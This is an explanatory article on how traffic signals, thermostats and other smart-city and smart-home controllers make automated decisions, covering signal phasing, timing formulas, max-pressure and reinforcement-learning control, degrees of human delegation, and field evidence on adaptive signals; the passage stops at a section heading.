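# Automated decisions in smart cities and smart homes: traffic, energy, environment, exceptional situations and accountability

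## What do smart cities and smart homes decide by themselves?

In a smart city, departments and utilities use networked sensors and software to run services such as traffic signals, electricity supply and drainage. A smart home has similar equipment on a smaller scale for heating, lighting, locks and appliances. Much of this technology only measures and reports. An air-quality station, for example, sends its readings to a website, and any response is left to a person. Other systems choose a command and carry it out. Most of these commands are small, such as holding a green light for four more seconds, starting a boiler or delaying a car's charging until midnight. "Deciding" here means only that the system picks the command without a person doing so at that moment. It does not imply that the device understands traffic or cold.

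The principle is old. Course material from the University of Illinois begins its history of the subject in 1788 with James Watt's centrifugal governor, which kept a steam engine at a roughly constant speed. Since then, more such devices have come to share one network, and less of their behaviour follows from rules that a person wrote.

### Sensing, deciding and acting

All of these systems repeatedly sense a condition, select a command, carry it out, and sense the result. Transport for NSW's *Traffic Signal Operation* (2024), the manual for signals in the Australian state of New South Wales, describes this process at a single junction. Wire loops in the road, each 4.5 metres long, detect vehicles at the stop line, and push buttons register pedestrians. The loops and buttons connect to a roadside cabinet that can take up to 48 vehicle inputs and 8 pedestrian inputs, and software in the cabinet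 sets the colours of the traffic lights.

When a car on a side street stops at a red light, the software records a demand for the signal phase that would let it go. A signal phase is a set of traffic movements that get a green light together because they do not conflict. The software keeps the demand even if the car creeps off the detector. When the side street's turn comes, its light stays green for at least a minimum time, typically 5 seconds. After that, each new car restarts a short timer. If the timer runs out and traffic is waiting elsewhere, the phase can end. The light then turns yellow, all directions are briefly red, and the next phase begins.

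A thermostat does the same with one input and one output. Control Guru's *Components of a Control Loop*, a teaching text for process engineers, uses the same diagram for home heating as for a commercial plant. A sensor measures the temperature of the house, and an on/off rule switches the heating. If the householder has chosen 20 degrees, the thermostat might start the boiler at 19.5 and stop it at 20.5. The margin keeps the boiler from switching every few seconds.

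The controller is the software or device that turns measurements into commands, such as the equipment in a roadside cabinet or the electronics in a thermostat. Its objective is the quantity that its designers built it to minimise or maximise. A thermostat's objective is to minimise the gap between the actual and chosen temperature or, in a more elaborate system, the heating bill. At a junction, the objective is often to minimise total vehicle delay, though engineers disagree about whether one number can represent what they want. The traffic researcher Aleksandar Stevanovic says in Scientific American's *Can Google Make Stoplights Smarter?* that an engineer can have five different goals within one hour.

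A constraint is a limit that the controller may not break, even to meet its objective. Minimum green time shows why a junction needs constraints as well as an objective. FHWA's *Traffic Signal Timing Manual*, an older handbook of the US Federal Highway Administration, cites simulations in which delay was lowest with a minimum green under 4 seconds and rose slightly between 4 and 8. The handbook still gives 7 to 15 seconds as typical for through traffic on a major road with a limit of 40 miles per hour or less, because a green that ends sooner than drivers expect can cause rear-end crashes. Other limits protect pedestrians. Transport for NSW divides the length of a crossing by a walking speed of 1.2 metres per second, which gives 10 seconds to clear a 12-metre road. Near a school or retirement home, it lets engineers assume 0.8 metres per second, which gives 15 seconds. Some constraints are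 built into the software, so the cabinet does not accept a yellow shorter than 3 seconds or longer than 6.4. A thermostat might similarly have a minimum of 5 degrees to keep the pipes from freezing.

A fallback is the simpler mode that a system enters when its normal control fails or someone switches it off. Signals in New South Wales normally take their timings from a regional computer, which can run up to 250 sets of signals. If the connection drops, each cabinet takes the order and length of its phases from stored plans, which engineers based on the traffic they expected at each time of day. Neighbouring junctions stay synchronised using the mains frequency or a crystal clock. A thermostat that takes its schedule from a supplier's server can also fall back on a temperature stored in the wall unit, if the supplier built it to do so.

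### Four ways of deciding

A fixed-rule controller follows instructions that a person wrote in advance for each case. The simplest traffic signals are pre-timed and give the same green time regardless of traffic. FHWA notes that they need no detectors, so a broken detector cannot disrupt them, and that they cannot adjust to unplanned changes in traffic. Actuated control, which served the car on the side street, uses fixed rules to extend or end a green when detectors register vehicles. Homes use trigger-action rules, such as "if the front door opens after dark, switch on the hall light." An engineer can read such rules and predict what the controller will do with a given input.

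Predictive control repeatedly forecasts the next few hours, computes the best plan for them, and carries out only the first step. At 2 p.m., a heating system might forecast a cold evening with expensive electricity from 5 to 8 p.m. and plan to warm the house beforehand. It runs the heat pump for 15 minutes, then discards the rest of the plan and computes a new one from fresh measurements. Replanning this often limits the effect of one bad forecast, but the method still needs a decent model of how fast the house loses heat.

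Reinforcement learning trains a controller by trial and error, usually in simulation, to collect the highest total reward. For a junction, the designers might subtract a point for each second each car waits. The software starts by switching signal phases more or less at random, and over many simulated hours, training strengthens the choices that raise the score. The result is a mathematical function that maps detector readings to phases. Nobody wrote its individual choices, and they are hard to work out from the function afterwards. Because the reward in this example counts only cars, the time pedestrians spend waiting has no effect on the training.

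A language-model agent is a large language model (software trained on large amounts of text) that reads a description of a situation and issues commands to devices or controllers. The description can include things the junction has no detector for, such as a crash in the left lane or an ambulance two streets away. However, the model needs time to produce an answer, and a wrong command can be worded as fluently as a right one. The label "AI" does not show which of these methods a system uses. Beijing Daily, in *北京19个路口上线AI红绿灯，拥堵指数下降约19%* (2026), reports that a "large model" drafts about 200 signal plans in 50 seconds for junctions in the Haidian district, but does not specify whether it is a language model.

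Real installations often combine methods in layers. *Traffic Signals in Microsimulation Modelling* (Roads and Maritime Services, 2018) describes two levels of control in the Sydney Coordinated Adaptive Traffic System (SCATS), which ran more than 4,300 sets of signals at the time. Regional computers set the length of the signal cycle, the division of green time within it and the time shift between neighbouring junctions. The local controller extends, shortens or skips phases as vehicles arrive. Even if an engineer replaced the upper level with a system trained in simulation, the local controller would still reject a two-second yellow light.

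### Four degrees of delegation

The way a controller computes a command does not determine how freely it may act on that command. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) argue in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* that autonomy is a deliberate design decision, separate from a system's capability. For example, the same traffic-signal timing software can send its result to an engineer's screen or directly to the signal cabinet. For equipment in streets and homes, the useful way to distinguish levels of autonomy is by what a person can still do about the command.

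At the lowest degree of automation, the system recommends a change and a person decides whether to apply it. Jascha Franklin-Hodge, Boston's former chief of streets, explains in Eno Center for Transportation's *Giving Boston the Green Light* that Google's Green Light has no direct link to the city's signal control. It might suggest moving five seconds from one phase to another, and an engineer accepts or rejects the suggestion. The boundary between this degree and the next can be unclear. *北京のクラウド制御型信号機、最適な信号時間をスマートに算出* (2026), from the Japanese edition of People's Daily Online, reports that a system from the mapping company Amap proposes timings for nearly 100 junctions in Beijing and the traffic authority applies them, about every 15 minutes outside rush hour. If every junction received a proposal each time, a single official would have to review close to 400 an hour, or one every nine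 seconds. The article does not describe how the authority reviews them, but at that pace a person's approval may be little more than a formality.

At higher levels of automation, the system acts within limits that people set beforehand. SCATS works this way, as do the traffic signals in Haidian, which, according to Beijing Daily, add 1 to 15 seconds of green time on their own.

A system may also act while a person keeps the power to override it. Caltrans (2026), California's transport department, allows a manual switch to put signals into flashing mode at any moment, whereas a programmed change must wait for a set point in the cycle. A householder who turns up a self-programming thermostat is also overriding it. The value of this power depends on how often someone is in a position to use it. City of Boston's *Mayor Wu Announces Expansion of Project Green Light Signal Optimization Program*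 reports that the city's traffic centre makes over 1,000 real-time signal adjustments a month. Boston has about 900 signalised junctions, so each gets little more than one adjustment a month on average, while a junction with a 90-second cycle completes nearly 29,000 cycles. Even if every adjustment were an override, people would be overriding very little of what the signals do.

At the highest degree of delegation, the system acts faster than a person could intervene. Signal cabinets contain a conflict monitor, a separate device that checks for faults such as green lights in two crossing directions. TxDOT's *Flashing Operation*, guidance from the Texas transport department, prescribes that signals flash red on every approach after a malfunction. The switch takes a fraction of a second. The most complete delegation at the junction thus goes to one of its simplest devices. Because the monitor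 has one job and leads to one known state, engineers can decide in advance whether they want what it does.

*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces scales of this kind to Sheridan and Verplank's ten levels of automation for remote-controlled undersea work. Feng and colleagues use five levels, named after the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. Their scale suits an assistant that works on a task for one user. It fits a junction less well, because the drivers and pedestrians who wait at the signal are not its users and have no role in the scale. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes that people cannot approve every action when a system takes very many of them, which is also true at junctions. It recommends human decisions at defined points, chosen by how risky, sensitive and reversible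 the action is.

### What makes a decision consequential

A clearance time that is too short is obviously dangerous, because it puts a pedestrian in front of moving cars and no later command can undo a collision. The harm from losing heat or power is harder to judge from outside the house. Lowering the temperature by two degrees for an evening affects only comfort in most homes, but it can endanger the health of a frail resident, as a power cut can for someone who relies on an electrical breathing aid. The harm from a delay also depends on whom it affects. Many cities use pre-emption, which interrupts normal signal operation to give an emergency vehicle a green light. When it fails, the ambulance loses perhaps half a minute, a delay that nobody else at the junction would notice.

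Other decisions matter only when their effects are added up. Five extra seconds at a red light for each of 20,000 drivers a day come to about 28 hours of waiting daily, or some 10,000 hours a year, at one junction. No driver loses enough time to complain, so the delay can persist for years unless someone measures it.

Performance figures for traffic control systems depend heavily on who measured them and how. A simulation can compare two controllers on identical traffic, but it covers only the conditions the modeller thought to include. An operator's figures come from real streets, but the operator has usually paid for the system or announced it publicly, and so may have an interest in good results. Field measurements made independently of the operator and supplier are the strongest evidence.

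### Exceptional situations

Designers build controllers mainly for ordinary days. Exceptional situations fall into three types, depending on how much the designers had prepared for them.

Some rare events have a planned procedure. When a train interrupts the traffic signals beside a level crossing, TxDOT permits the signals to flash until the train has passed. Similarly, a home battery can take over during a power cut. In these cases, a specific input triggers a specific response, so engineers can rehearse the whole sequence.

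In an unplanned combination, each event is familiar on its own. FHWA explains that a maximum green time protects a junction against a broken detector that constantly registers a car, because the green ends anyway. Some controllers in New South Wales can also pass unused green time from one phase to another, which helps when traffic is heavy in one direction in the morning and in the other at night. If a controller does both, the phase with the broken detector runs to its maximum and then receives the time that the other phases did not use. Transport for NSW warns of this, but it might surprise engineers elsewhere. In a home, an unplanned combination could arise from demand response, the practice of shifting or cutting electricity use on request. A utility might turn down the heating remotely on a freezing evening, and the internet connection might then fail before the command to turn it back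 up arrives.

The remaining events lie outside the data and models used in design. An engineer may train a junction's controller on years of simulated commuting, and then a wildfire sends a whole town out along one road, with drivers using both sides. None of the controller's detector inputs indicates an evacuation, so it keeps choosing signal phases from readings that no longer mean what they meant in training. Engineers can afterwards write a procedure for the next evacuation, which makes it a planned case. In a home, a thermostat that takes a lack of movement to mean that everyone has gone out will turn down the heating even when the resident is lying injured on the floor.

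## How does a traffic signal decide who gets the green light?

An ordinary four-way junction has twelve vehicle movements, because traffic from each direction can turn left, go straight or turn right. The controller chooses which of them get green next and for how long. Engineers settle much of this in advance by setting which movements may share a green, how short a green may be, and how much time must pass before crossing traffic starts. Control methods differ in how they make the remaining choices.

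### Separating movements that conflict

Traffic in the United States keeps to the right, so a left turn crosses the path of oncoming cars. Most junctions there use a standard scheme of up to eight phases, in which odd numbers serve left turns and even numbers serve traffic going straight on or turning right. For a main street that runs north-south, the scheme looks like this:

| | Main street, first | Main street, second | Side street, first | Side street, second |
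|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ring 1 | 1: northbound left | 2: southbound straight | 3: eastbound left | 4: westbound straight |
| Ring 2 | 5: southbound left | 6: northbound straight | 7: westbound left | 8: eastbound straight |

Each row is a ring, a sequence of phases that conflict and so must run one at a time. Two phases from different rings may run together if they belong to the same street. The barrier separates the two streets' phases, and both rings must cross it at the same moment, so no side-street light turns green while a main-street phase is running. These rules leave eight permitted pairs: 1 or 2 with 5 or 6, and 3 or 4 with 7 or 8.

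Two rings waste less time than one fixed sequence of pairs. In an example from the University of Idaho's *Traffic Signal Systems Operations and Design*, a course text, the northbound left turn (phase 1) needs 10 seconds and the southbound left turn (phase 5) needs 20. When phase 1 ends, phase 2 starts immediately, while phase 5 continues. If phase 2 then runs for 30 seconds and phase 6 for 20, both rings reach the barrier after 40 seconds. The two rings' totals rarely match. If ring 1 needs 40 seconds and ring 2 only 35, phase 6 stays green five seconds longer than its traffic needs.

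The diagram also has a safety use. Oregon DOT's *Traffic Signal Design Manual* (2025) calls it critical for configuring the conflict monitor in the signal cabinet.

Some conflicts still remain, because at many junctions drivers may turn left on an ordinary green if they find a gap in the oncoming traffic. FHWA's *Signalized Intersections* (2004) describes a hazard of this arrangement, the "yellow trap". A driver waiting to turn left sees the light go yellow, assumes that oncoming drivers have a yellow too, and turns into traffic that still has a green. Engineers avoid the trap by starting or ending both left-turn phases together, or by giving left turns a separate signal. A controller that is free to reorder phases could recreate the trap even if it shows only permitted pairs of phases.

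### Minimum green, yellow and all-red

A minimum green has to be long enough to meet drivers' expectations, and sometimes also to clear waiting cars or let pedestrians cross. If the only detector is some distance before the stop line, the controller cannot detect cars already waiting between the two. FHWA then sets the minimum at 3 seconds plus 2 seconds for each car that fits in that space, or 11 seconds for a detector 100 feet (30 metres) back. If pedestrians cross beside the traffic and have no push button, every green has to be long enough for them, even when nobody is crossing. A 60-foot crossing needs about 7 seconds of walk signal and 17 seconds to finish crossing.

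FHWA gives one formula for the yellow and another for the all-red interval after it, in which the junction empties. On a level road:

yellow = reaction time + speed ÷ (2 × deceleration)

all-red = (junction width + vehicle length) ÷ speed

The yellow light lasts long enough that a driver who is too close to stop can reach the junction before the red. With a reaction time of 1 second and a deceleration of 10 feet per second squared, an approach speed of 30 miles per hour requires a yellow of 3.2 seconds. A 20-foot car then needs about 2 seconds to clear a junction 70 feet wide. Each change of phase therefore takes about 5.2 seconds, during which little traffic moves. This lost time matters for every method below, because a controller that switches too often spends much of its time on yellow and red.

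The evidence of a safety benefit is stronger for well-timed yellow lights than for longer all-red times. According to an FHWA fact sheet, well-timed yellows reduce red-light running by 36 to 50 percent and crashes by 8 to 14 percent. In a Minnesota study cited in FHWA's timing manual, crashes fell for about a year with longer all-red times, but the reduction didn't last.

### Fixed-time plans and actuated control

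A fixed-time plan has three settings. The cycle length is the time the signal takes to run through all its phases once. The split is each phase's share of the cycle. The offset is the delay between green starting at one junction and at the next. Engineers calculate these settings from past traffic counts. The method suits city centres, where junctions are close together and traffic is much the same every weekday. Because every green starts and ends on schedule, engineers can time neighbouring signals so that a group of cars meets one green after another.

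Under actuated control, the length of a green light depends on arriving cars rather than a fixed schedule. Each new car restarts a timer, and if the timer runs out, the phase ends in what engineers call a gap-out. If cars keep coming, the phase ends at its maximum green, a max-out. FHWA gives 40 to 60 seconds as a typical maximum for through traffic on a major road with a speed limit of 40 miles per hour or less. The countdown to the maximum begins only when someone is waiting on a conflicting phase, so the main road can stay green all night if nobody else comes. FHWA takes frequent gap-outs in light traffic, with an occasional max-out at rush hour, as a sign that the maximum is well chosen.

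The gap rule depends only on the traffic that already has green, so a thin stream of cars, each arriving just before the timer runs out, can hold the green for the maximum time while twenty cars wait at the red. The controller registers demand on the other street but does not account for how many cars are waiting. It may also end a green just before a large group arrives from the previous junction, because the detector does not cover the road further back.

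### SCOOT and SCATS

SCOOT (Split Cycle Offset Optimisation Technique) and SCATS address part of this problem by centrally revising all three settings as traffic changes. If a side road's queue keeps growing, they can increase that road's split. If traffic rises everywhere, they can lengthen the cycle so that phase changes take up a smaller share of the time.

The three settings depend on one another. Suppose junctions A and B are 400 metres apart on a road where cars travel at 50 kilometres per hour. A car takes 29 seconds to get from A to B, so an offset of 29 seconds gives eastbound traffic a green at both. Westbound cars that leave B at the start of its green reach A 29 seconds later, which is 58 seconds into A's cycle. If the cycle lasts 90 seconds and the main road has green for the first 45, these cars arrive at a red and wait 32 seconds. A 58-second cycle would serve both directions,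 because A would be turning green again as they arrived. But four phase changes of 5.2 seconds each take up 23 percent of a 90-second cycle and 36 percent of a 58-second one, so the shorter cycle would reduce the junction's capacity.

Al Asif, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *A Review of Max-Pressure Traffic Signal Control Algorithms*, write that in centralised systems of this kind, the communication and computing load grows with the network, and a failure at the centre can disrupt coordination over a large area. Other adaptive systems, such as OPAC and RHODES, use a form of predictive control that chooses signal timings from forecast arrivals. These forecasts become less reliable the further ahead they extend. Pei, Borger and colleagues (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Intelligent Traffic Control*, write that SCOOT and SCATS perform worse when demand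 departs from the patterns assumed in their design, for example after an incident.

### Max pressure

Max pressure needs neither a central computer nor a forecast. Tassiulas and Ephremides developed the method in 1992 for sending data through radio networks, and Wongpiromsarn and colleagues (2012) and Varaiya (2013) independently adapted it to traffic signals. At each decision, the controller computes a pressure for every phase and gives green to the phase with the highest one:

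pressure of a phase = sum over its movements of: saturation flow × (upstream queue − expected downstream queue)

Saturation flow is the rate at which a queue drives off during a steady green. The upstream queue is the number of vehicles waiting to make the movement. The expected downstream queue is the average of the queues at the far end of the road they are about to enter, weighted by the share of drivers who usually take each exit.

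Suppose two streets cross at a junction, each counted as a single movement with a saturation flow of 1. North-south has 12 vehicles waiting. On the road beyond, 12 vehicles are waiting to go straight on and 4 to turn left, and three quarters of drivers usually go straight. Weighted by those shares, the downstream queue is 0.75 × 12 + 0.25 × 4 = 10, so the pressure is 12 − 10 = 2. East-west has 8 vehicles waiting and 1 downstream, so its pressure is 8 − 1 = 7. East-west gets the green although its queue is shorter, because a north-south green would mostly move cars from one queue into another, while the road to the east is nearly clear. If north-south had four times the saturation flow, its pressure would be 4 × 2 = 8 and it would get the green instead.

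Varaiya proved in 2013 that, in a simplified model of a road network, no other method of controlling signals can handle more traffic than max pressure. Demand is feasible if some division of green time lets every movement discharge vehicles faster than they arrive. For instance, a movement with 600 arrivals an hour and a saturation flow of 1,800 vehicles an hour needs green for more than a third of the time. For any feasible demand, max pressure keeps the long-run average queue below a finite limit, and it needs no advance information about demand.

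The proof uses the sum of the squared queue lengths, which rises steeply when any one queue gets long. At each step, max pressure chooses the phases that minimise an upper bound on the expected growth of this sum. Al Asif and colleagues show that for feasible demand the expected change is at most *k* − *εQ*, where *Q* measures the current size of the queues and *k* and *ε* are positive constants. Once *Q* exceeds *k*/*ε*, the sum is expected to shrink, so the queues cannot keep growing.

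This is a guarantee about throughput, and it sets no limit on how long one driver waits. With a pure version of the rule, a single car on a side street has a pressure of 1 and can wait for as long as the main road's pressure stays higher. The result also rests on strong assumptions:

- Vehicles that leave one queue join the next immediately, with no travel time.
- Queues take up no space, so a road can never fill up.
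- Each turning movement has its own queue, whereas on real roads drivers going straight and drivers turning often share a lane.
- The shares of drivers who turn or go straight are known and do not change with traffic or signals.
- Arrivals vary at random, but their average stays the same.

The assumption about space is probably the most troublesome in a city. Ten cars may fill a short block and leave a long one almost empty, but the formula treats both queues alike. Some versions therefore divide each queue by the number of vehicles its road can hold. *sumoITScontrol*, a collection of controllers for traffic simulations, describes this as a way to address the risk of queues spilling back into neighbouring junctions. But one more car then adds more pressure on a short road than on a long one, which can give short roads needlessly long green lights when traffic is light.

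A radio network can switch links with almost no delay, but a junction loses several seconds at each change, and pedestrians need crossing time that has no equivalent in a data network. Some versions of the method keep the phases in a fixed order and use pressure only to divide up the cycle. Mercader and colleagues built one in 2020 that gives every phase a minimum green and measures travel times instead of queues. Its test results give only modest support to the method, despite the strong theorem behind it. According to Al Asif and colleagues, it cut travel time by 4 percent compared with an optimised fixed-time plan in a field trial, but made journeys longer in simulation.

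### Reinforcement learning

With max pressure, a person writes the formula that ranks the phases, whereas reinforcement learning produces the ranking through training. *Evaluating the Robustness of Reinforcement Learning based Adaptive Traffic Signal Control* (Kwesiga, Guin and colleagues, 2026) applies reinforcement learning to the full eight-phase scheme at an imaginary junction in SUMO, a simulator that models each vehicle separately. Its formulation has three parts.

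The *state* is the information the controller receives. It consists of the number of vehicles in each lane and how long each phase has been green, with a zero for phases that are not currently green. The junction has ten approach lanes and eight phases, so the state is a list of 18 numbers. The vehicle counts would have to come from cameras or connected cars, since a single wire loop at the stop line cannot count all the vehicles in a lane.

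The *action* is the next compatible pair of phases, chosen from the eight pairs that the rings and barrier allow.

The *reward* is the negative sum of all vehicles' delays, each divided by a maximum expected delay of 300 seconds. Three cars with delays of 30, 60 and 90 seconds give −(0.1 + 0.2 + 0.3) = −0.6. Delay accumulates, so a car that has waited 240 seconds counts as much as eight cars that have each waited 30. The lone driver on the side street therefore counts for more as time passes, unlike under max pressure based on queue lengths. Neither the state nor the reward includes pedestrians.

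For example, northbound traffic might have a green light both for turning left (phase 1) and for going straight (phase 6). Phase 1 has run for 9 seconds, past its minimum of 5, but phase 6 has run for only 3 seconds and has a minimum of 7. The software first works out which pairs of phases are feasible. Phase 6 has to continue, so the controller can either keep phases 1 and 6 or replace phase 1 with phase 2. The other six pairs would cut phase 6 short.

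A neural network (the mathematical function that training adjusts) then turns the state into a score for each of the eight pairs, and the scores become probabilities. Suppose side-street phases 3 and 8 get 50 percent, 2 and 6 get 24 percent, 1 and 6 get 6 percent, and the other pairs share the remaining 20 percent. Before the choice, action masking replaces the score of every infeasible pair with a very large negative number, which reduces its probability to practically zero. The two feasible pairs keep their proportions, so 2 and 6 rises to 80 percent and 1 and 6 to 20 percent. If the controller picks 2 and 6, phase 1 goes through its yellow and all-red, phase 6 stays green, and phase 2 begins. The side street waits for a later decision, even though it had the highest probability before masking.

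During training, a second network estimates the total future reward from each state. Suppose it estimated −50 before a decision and −48 afterwards, with a reward of −0.6 in between. Kwesiga and colleagues multiply future values by 0.99, so the result is −0.6 + 0.99 × (−48) = −48.1. This is about 1.9 better than the original estimate, so training makes that choice more likely in similar states. The training method, proximal policy optimisation, removes any benefit from changing a choice's probability by more than about a fifth in one update, which keeps a few lucky results from distorting the controller. Such training commonly takes thousands of simulated runs, and Kwesiga and colleagues found that a controller trained on one traffic pattern did worse under very different demand.

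The minimum greens, the yellow and all-red times and the barrier lie outside the learned part, so they would still hold if a network that chose at random, or a language model such as Traffic-R1, replaced it. This protection covers only rules that someone has written down. Masking does not prevent a pedestrian from waiting ten minutes unless an engineer adds a limit on waiting, and the yellow trap would also need its own rule. The yellow trap could not arise in this study because the simulated drivers turned left only when they had a phase to themselves.

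### Why many junctions are harder than one

A controller for one junction chooses among eight pairs. Nine junctions with eight options each have 8⁹, or about 134 million, combinations at every step, too many to compare one by one. Controlling each junction separately makes the problem manageable but ignores the traffic that passes between them. A green light at one junction releases a group of cars that reaches the next half a minute later. If the road between them is already full, the queue reaches back into the first junction, and cars there can't move even when their light is green.

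Pei and colleagues tried a compromise on a simulated grid of nine junctions, with block lengths taken from central Athens. Each junction has its own learning controller, which receives 64 numbers describing approaching traffic and 15 describing the signals at the junction and its four neighbours. The controllers run identical copies of one network, so what happens at any junction helps train all nine. The safety rule is fixed here too, and the network cannot shorten the 5-second clearance at each signal change.

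Pei and colleagues train each controller on the total reward of all nine junctions. If each controller were trained only on its own reward, it could gain by sending cars into a neighbour's queue. Sharing the total removes that advantage but makes learning noisier, because a good choice at one junction can coincide with bad ones at the other eight. Neighbouring controllers also change during training, so a choice that worked early may fail later.

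Max pressure includes downstream traffic in its formula, and each controller can run without contact with the rest of the network, so a city can install it one junction at a time. But the formula covers only the next block, and it does not set offsets. *Two-layer adaptive signal control framework for large-scale dynamically-congested networks* (2022) leaves cycle lengths and offsets to a separate plan and uses max pressure only to divide the green time. Its other layer, perimeter control, limits how many vehicles enter a congested district. A driver may then wait at a red light on the edge of the district even though the next block is empty, because the signal is meant to relieve a jam several junctions away.

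## How much do automated signals help, and whose waiting time counts?

Adaptive signals tend to shorten car journeys where the old timings were poor, but may not shorten them at all where engineers had already timed the signals well. A University of Florida team measured eight roads and found that travel time fell by about 9 percent on average. Suppliers and city governments often report gains two or three times as large. The difference comes partly from who did the measuring and how, and partly from the older system they chose for comparison. Few of these figures include pedestrians.

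### Figures from Google and Beijing

Green Light, the Google service whose suggestions Boston's engineers accept or reject, uses trips recorded by Google Maps to model how cars stop and start at a junction. It then looks for improvements, such as coordinating two neighbouring signals that run independently. Matias (2023) writes in *Project Green Light's work to reduce urban emissions using AI* that the service could reduce stops by up to 30 percent and emissions at junctions by up to 10 percent.

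The figure for stops is better supported than the figure for emissions. Google estimated the change in stops by comparing traffic before and after cities applied its suggestions in tests in 2022 and 2023. It calculated emissions rather than measuring them, using a US Department of Energy model and treating all traffic as one type of fuel-burning vehicle. The evidence on stops is still weak, because a school holiday or the end of roadworks can also reduce them. Ruling that out would require a comparison with similar junctions that kept their old timings, and Matias mentions none. The figure also covers only changes that engineers chose to apply, so it does not show what the software would achieve by itself. Google's *Our project to reduce traffic emissions with AI has expanded*, a later announcement covering 18 cities and 114 junctions in Boston, repeats the percentages and still calls them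 early numbers.

In Beijing's Haidian district, the software automatically adds 1 to 15 seconds of green when a junction is congested. Either another phase gets less green or the whole cycle gets longer, so someone else waits longer. Beijing Daily reports that speeds rose by about 21 percent and a congestion index fell by about 19 percent at 13 of the 19 junctions. Over the same distance, a 21 percent increase in speed cuts travel time by about 17 percent.

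The article gives no dates for the comparison, no definition of the index and no results for the other six junctions. It also omits who took the measurements and how long pedestrians waited. It describes traditional signals as keeping the same timing 24 hours a day. If these 13 junctions had such signals before, almost any adjustment to traffic would probably have helped.

### Field tests of adaptive signals

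SURTRAC (Scalable Urban Traffic Control) is a form of predictive control from Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh. Cameras detect approaching cars, and a computer in the signal cabinet groups them into clusters, such as a queue or a set of cars that left the previous junction together. The computer works out which order of letting the clusters through gives the least total delay, and can revise the plan every second. It also sends neighbouring junctions a forecast of the cars about to leave its own. The ordinary signal controller still enforces minimum green times and other safety limits.

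Smith, Barlow and colleagues (2013) tested the SURTRAC signal system at nine Pittsburgh junctions. They used a GPS app to record drives along the 12 busiest routes, three times in each of four periods of the day, plus one Friday rush hour. They did this in March 2012 with the old signals and again in June with SURTRAC. Overall, travel time fell by 26 percent and waiting time by 41 percent. The reported 21 percent cut in emissions was calculated from fuel use.

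The measured journeys were real but few, and the people who built the system did the measuring. The result also varied with how the old signals were controlled. Travel time fell most at midday (33 percent), when most of the old signals had used actuated control without coordination. In each of the other three periods, four of the 12 routes did worse on at least one measure.

Khattak, Magalotti and Fontaine (2020) later studied SURTRAC at 23 junctions in *Operational performance evaluation of adaptive traffic control systems*, with some help from the Carnegie Mellon team in collecting data. They compared traffic with the system on and off, using GPS drives and six months of commercial traffic data. With it on, cars stopped significantly less often and westbound journeys were faster in both rush hours, but midday speeds fell significantly on Center, one of the main streets in the study. This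 supports the claim that SURTRAC helps, though less uniformly than the pilot's averages suggest.

*Before and After-Implementation Studies of Advanced Signal Control Technologies in Florida* (Elefteriadou, Manjunatha and colleagues, 2019) compares two commercial adaptive systems, InSync and SynchroGreen, with the earlier signal plans, which changed by time of day. The state's transport department commissioned the study and the university did the evaluation. All eight roads improved in at least one direction, but only four improved in both. The system on Newberry Road in Gainesville performed so badly that it was removed. That road had more than eight signals per mile, the most of the eight roads, and the researchers found that adaptive control generally worked better where junctions were further apart and side streets were quiet.

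In *Evaluating ASCT Operations for Dodge Street Corridor*, Sharma, Poddar and colleagues (2021) found that adaptive signal control did not improve travel times on Dodge Street in Omaha, Nebraska, in the first stage. After a second round of adjustments, travel times were still higher than under the plans it had replaced, in most cases by less than 10 percent. The city switched the system off in the evening rush hour. When traffic fell during the COVID-19 lockdown, however, the system shortened its signal cycles to match, which a fixed plan could not have done.

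Mesa, Arizona, switched off its adaptive system for about 30 days and ran coordinated plans instead. According to FHWA's *Measures of Effectiveness and Validation Guidance for Adaptive Signal Control Technologies*, average travel times from GPS test drives did not differ clearly between the two. The results from Omaha and Mesa suggest that adaptive control can improve little on a well-made plan on a main road with predictable traffic.

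Max pressure has far less field evidence. Mercader and colleagues measured their 4 percent gain at a single junction in Jerusalem, and their paper, *Max-pressure traffic controller based on travel times* (2020), describes the trial as probably the first real use of the method at a signal. *Towards Implementation of Max-Pressure Signal Timing on Minnesotan Roads*, from the University of Minnesota Center for Transportation Studies, reports cuts in delay that sometimes exceeded 50 percent in simulations. The researchers tried different cycle lengths and time steps and found settings that worked well for most junctions and periods, so untuned settings would presumably do worse. By March 2025, the method worked with Hennepin County's signal hardware and a field test was the next step, according to Minnesota Transportation Research's *Refining Max Pressure Traffic Signal Control to Improve Traffic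 Flow* (2025).

### The choice of baseline

A percentage improvement depends on the old system as much as on the new one. Alsaqabi (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning–Based Traffic Signal Control for IoT-Enabled Intersections*, shows this with a simulated junction on Kuwait's Second Ring Road. He trained a controller by reinforcement learning and compared it with two simpler methods on the same traffic:

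| Method | Average delay per vehicle | Reduction achieved by the trained controller |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed-time | 50.7 seconds | 46.3% |
| Actuated | 41.5 seconds | 34.4% |
| Reinforcement learning | 27.2 seconds | |

The trained controller saves 23.5 seconds compared with fixed-time control. The actuated rule, which needs no training, saves 9.2 of those seconds. For a city that already has detectors and actuated signals, the relevant figure is therefore the trained controller's 34.4 percent improvement over the actuated rule.

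Even that may be too high for a real junction. Alsaqabi's version of actuated control sets the length of the green from the number of cars in the queue, so that 25 waiting cars get 37.5 seconds, whereas ordinary actuated control waits for a gap in the traffic. Every phase also lasts at least 15 seconds, even if nobody is waiting, while many real controllers can skip an empty phase. The fixed-time plan is easy to beat because it keeps the same green times all day, and many cities change plans for rush hour. Alsaqabi did tune the actuated rule before the comparison, and all three methods had to obey the same limits. But the cars are all identical and their drivers never run a red light, and the controller has not run a real signal, unlike the language model Traffic-R1, which had a six-week field trial.

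A simulation can at least use the city's own signal plan as the baseline. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Simulation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Traffic Signal Control in Toronto, Canada* (2026) summarises such a simulation for 12 junctions on Sheppard Avenue. The trained controller reduced the total time vehicles spent in the network by a little under a fifth, from about 2,303 hours to 1,878. This comparison is closer to the question the city faces, although the plan may have been out of date.

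Engineers can often improve old signal plans without any adaptive system. They usually retime signals every three to five years. Sharma and colleagues cite older evidence that retiming has cut delay by 13 to 37 percent and stops by 10 to 49 percent at some locations, for up to $4,500 per junction. Green Light's figure of up to 30 percent fewer stops falls within the range for stops. Green Light's main advantage may therefore be cost, since a city does not need new sensors or manual counts to identify which signals to retime. In a fair trial of a system that adjusts signals continuously, engineers would retime the old signals first and then measure what the new system adds.

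### Counting vehicles or people

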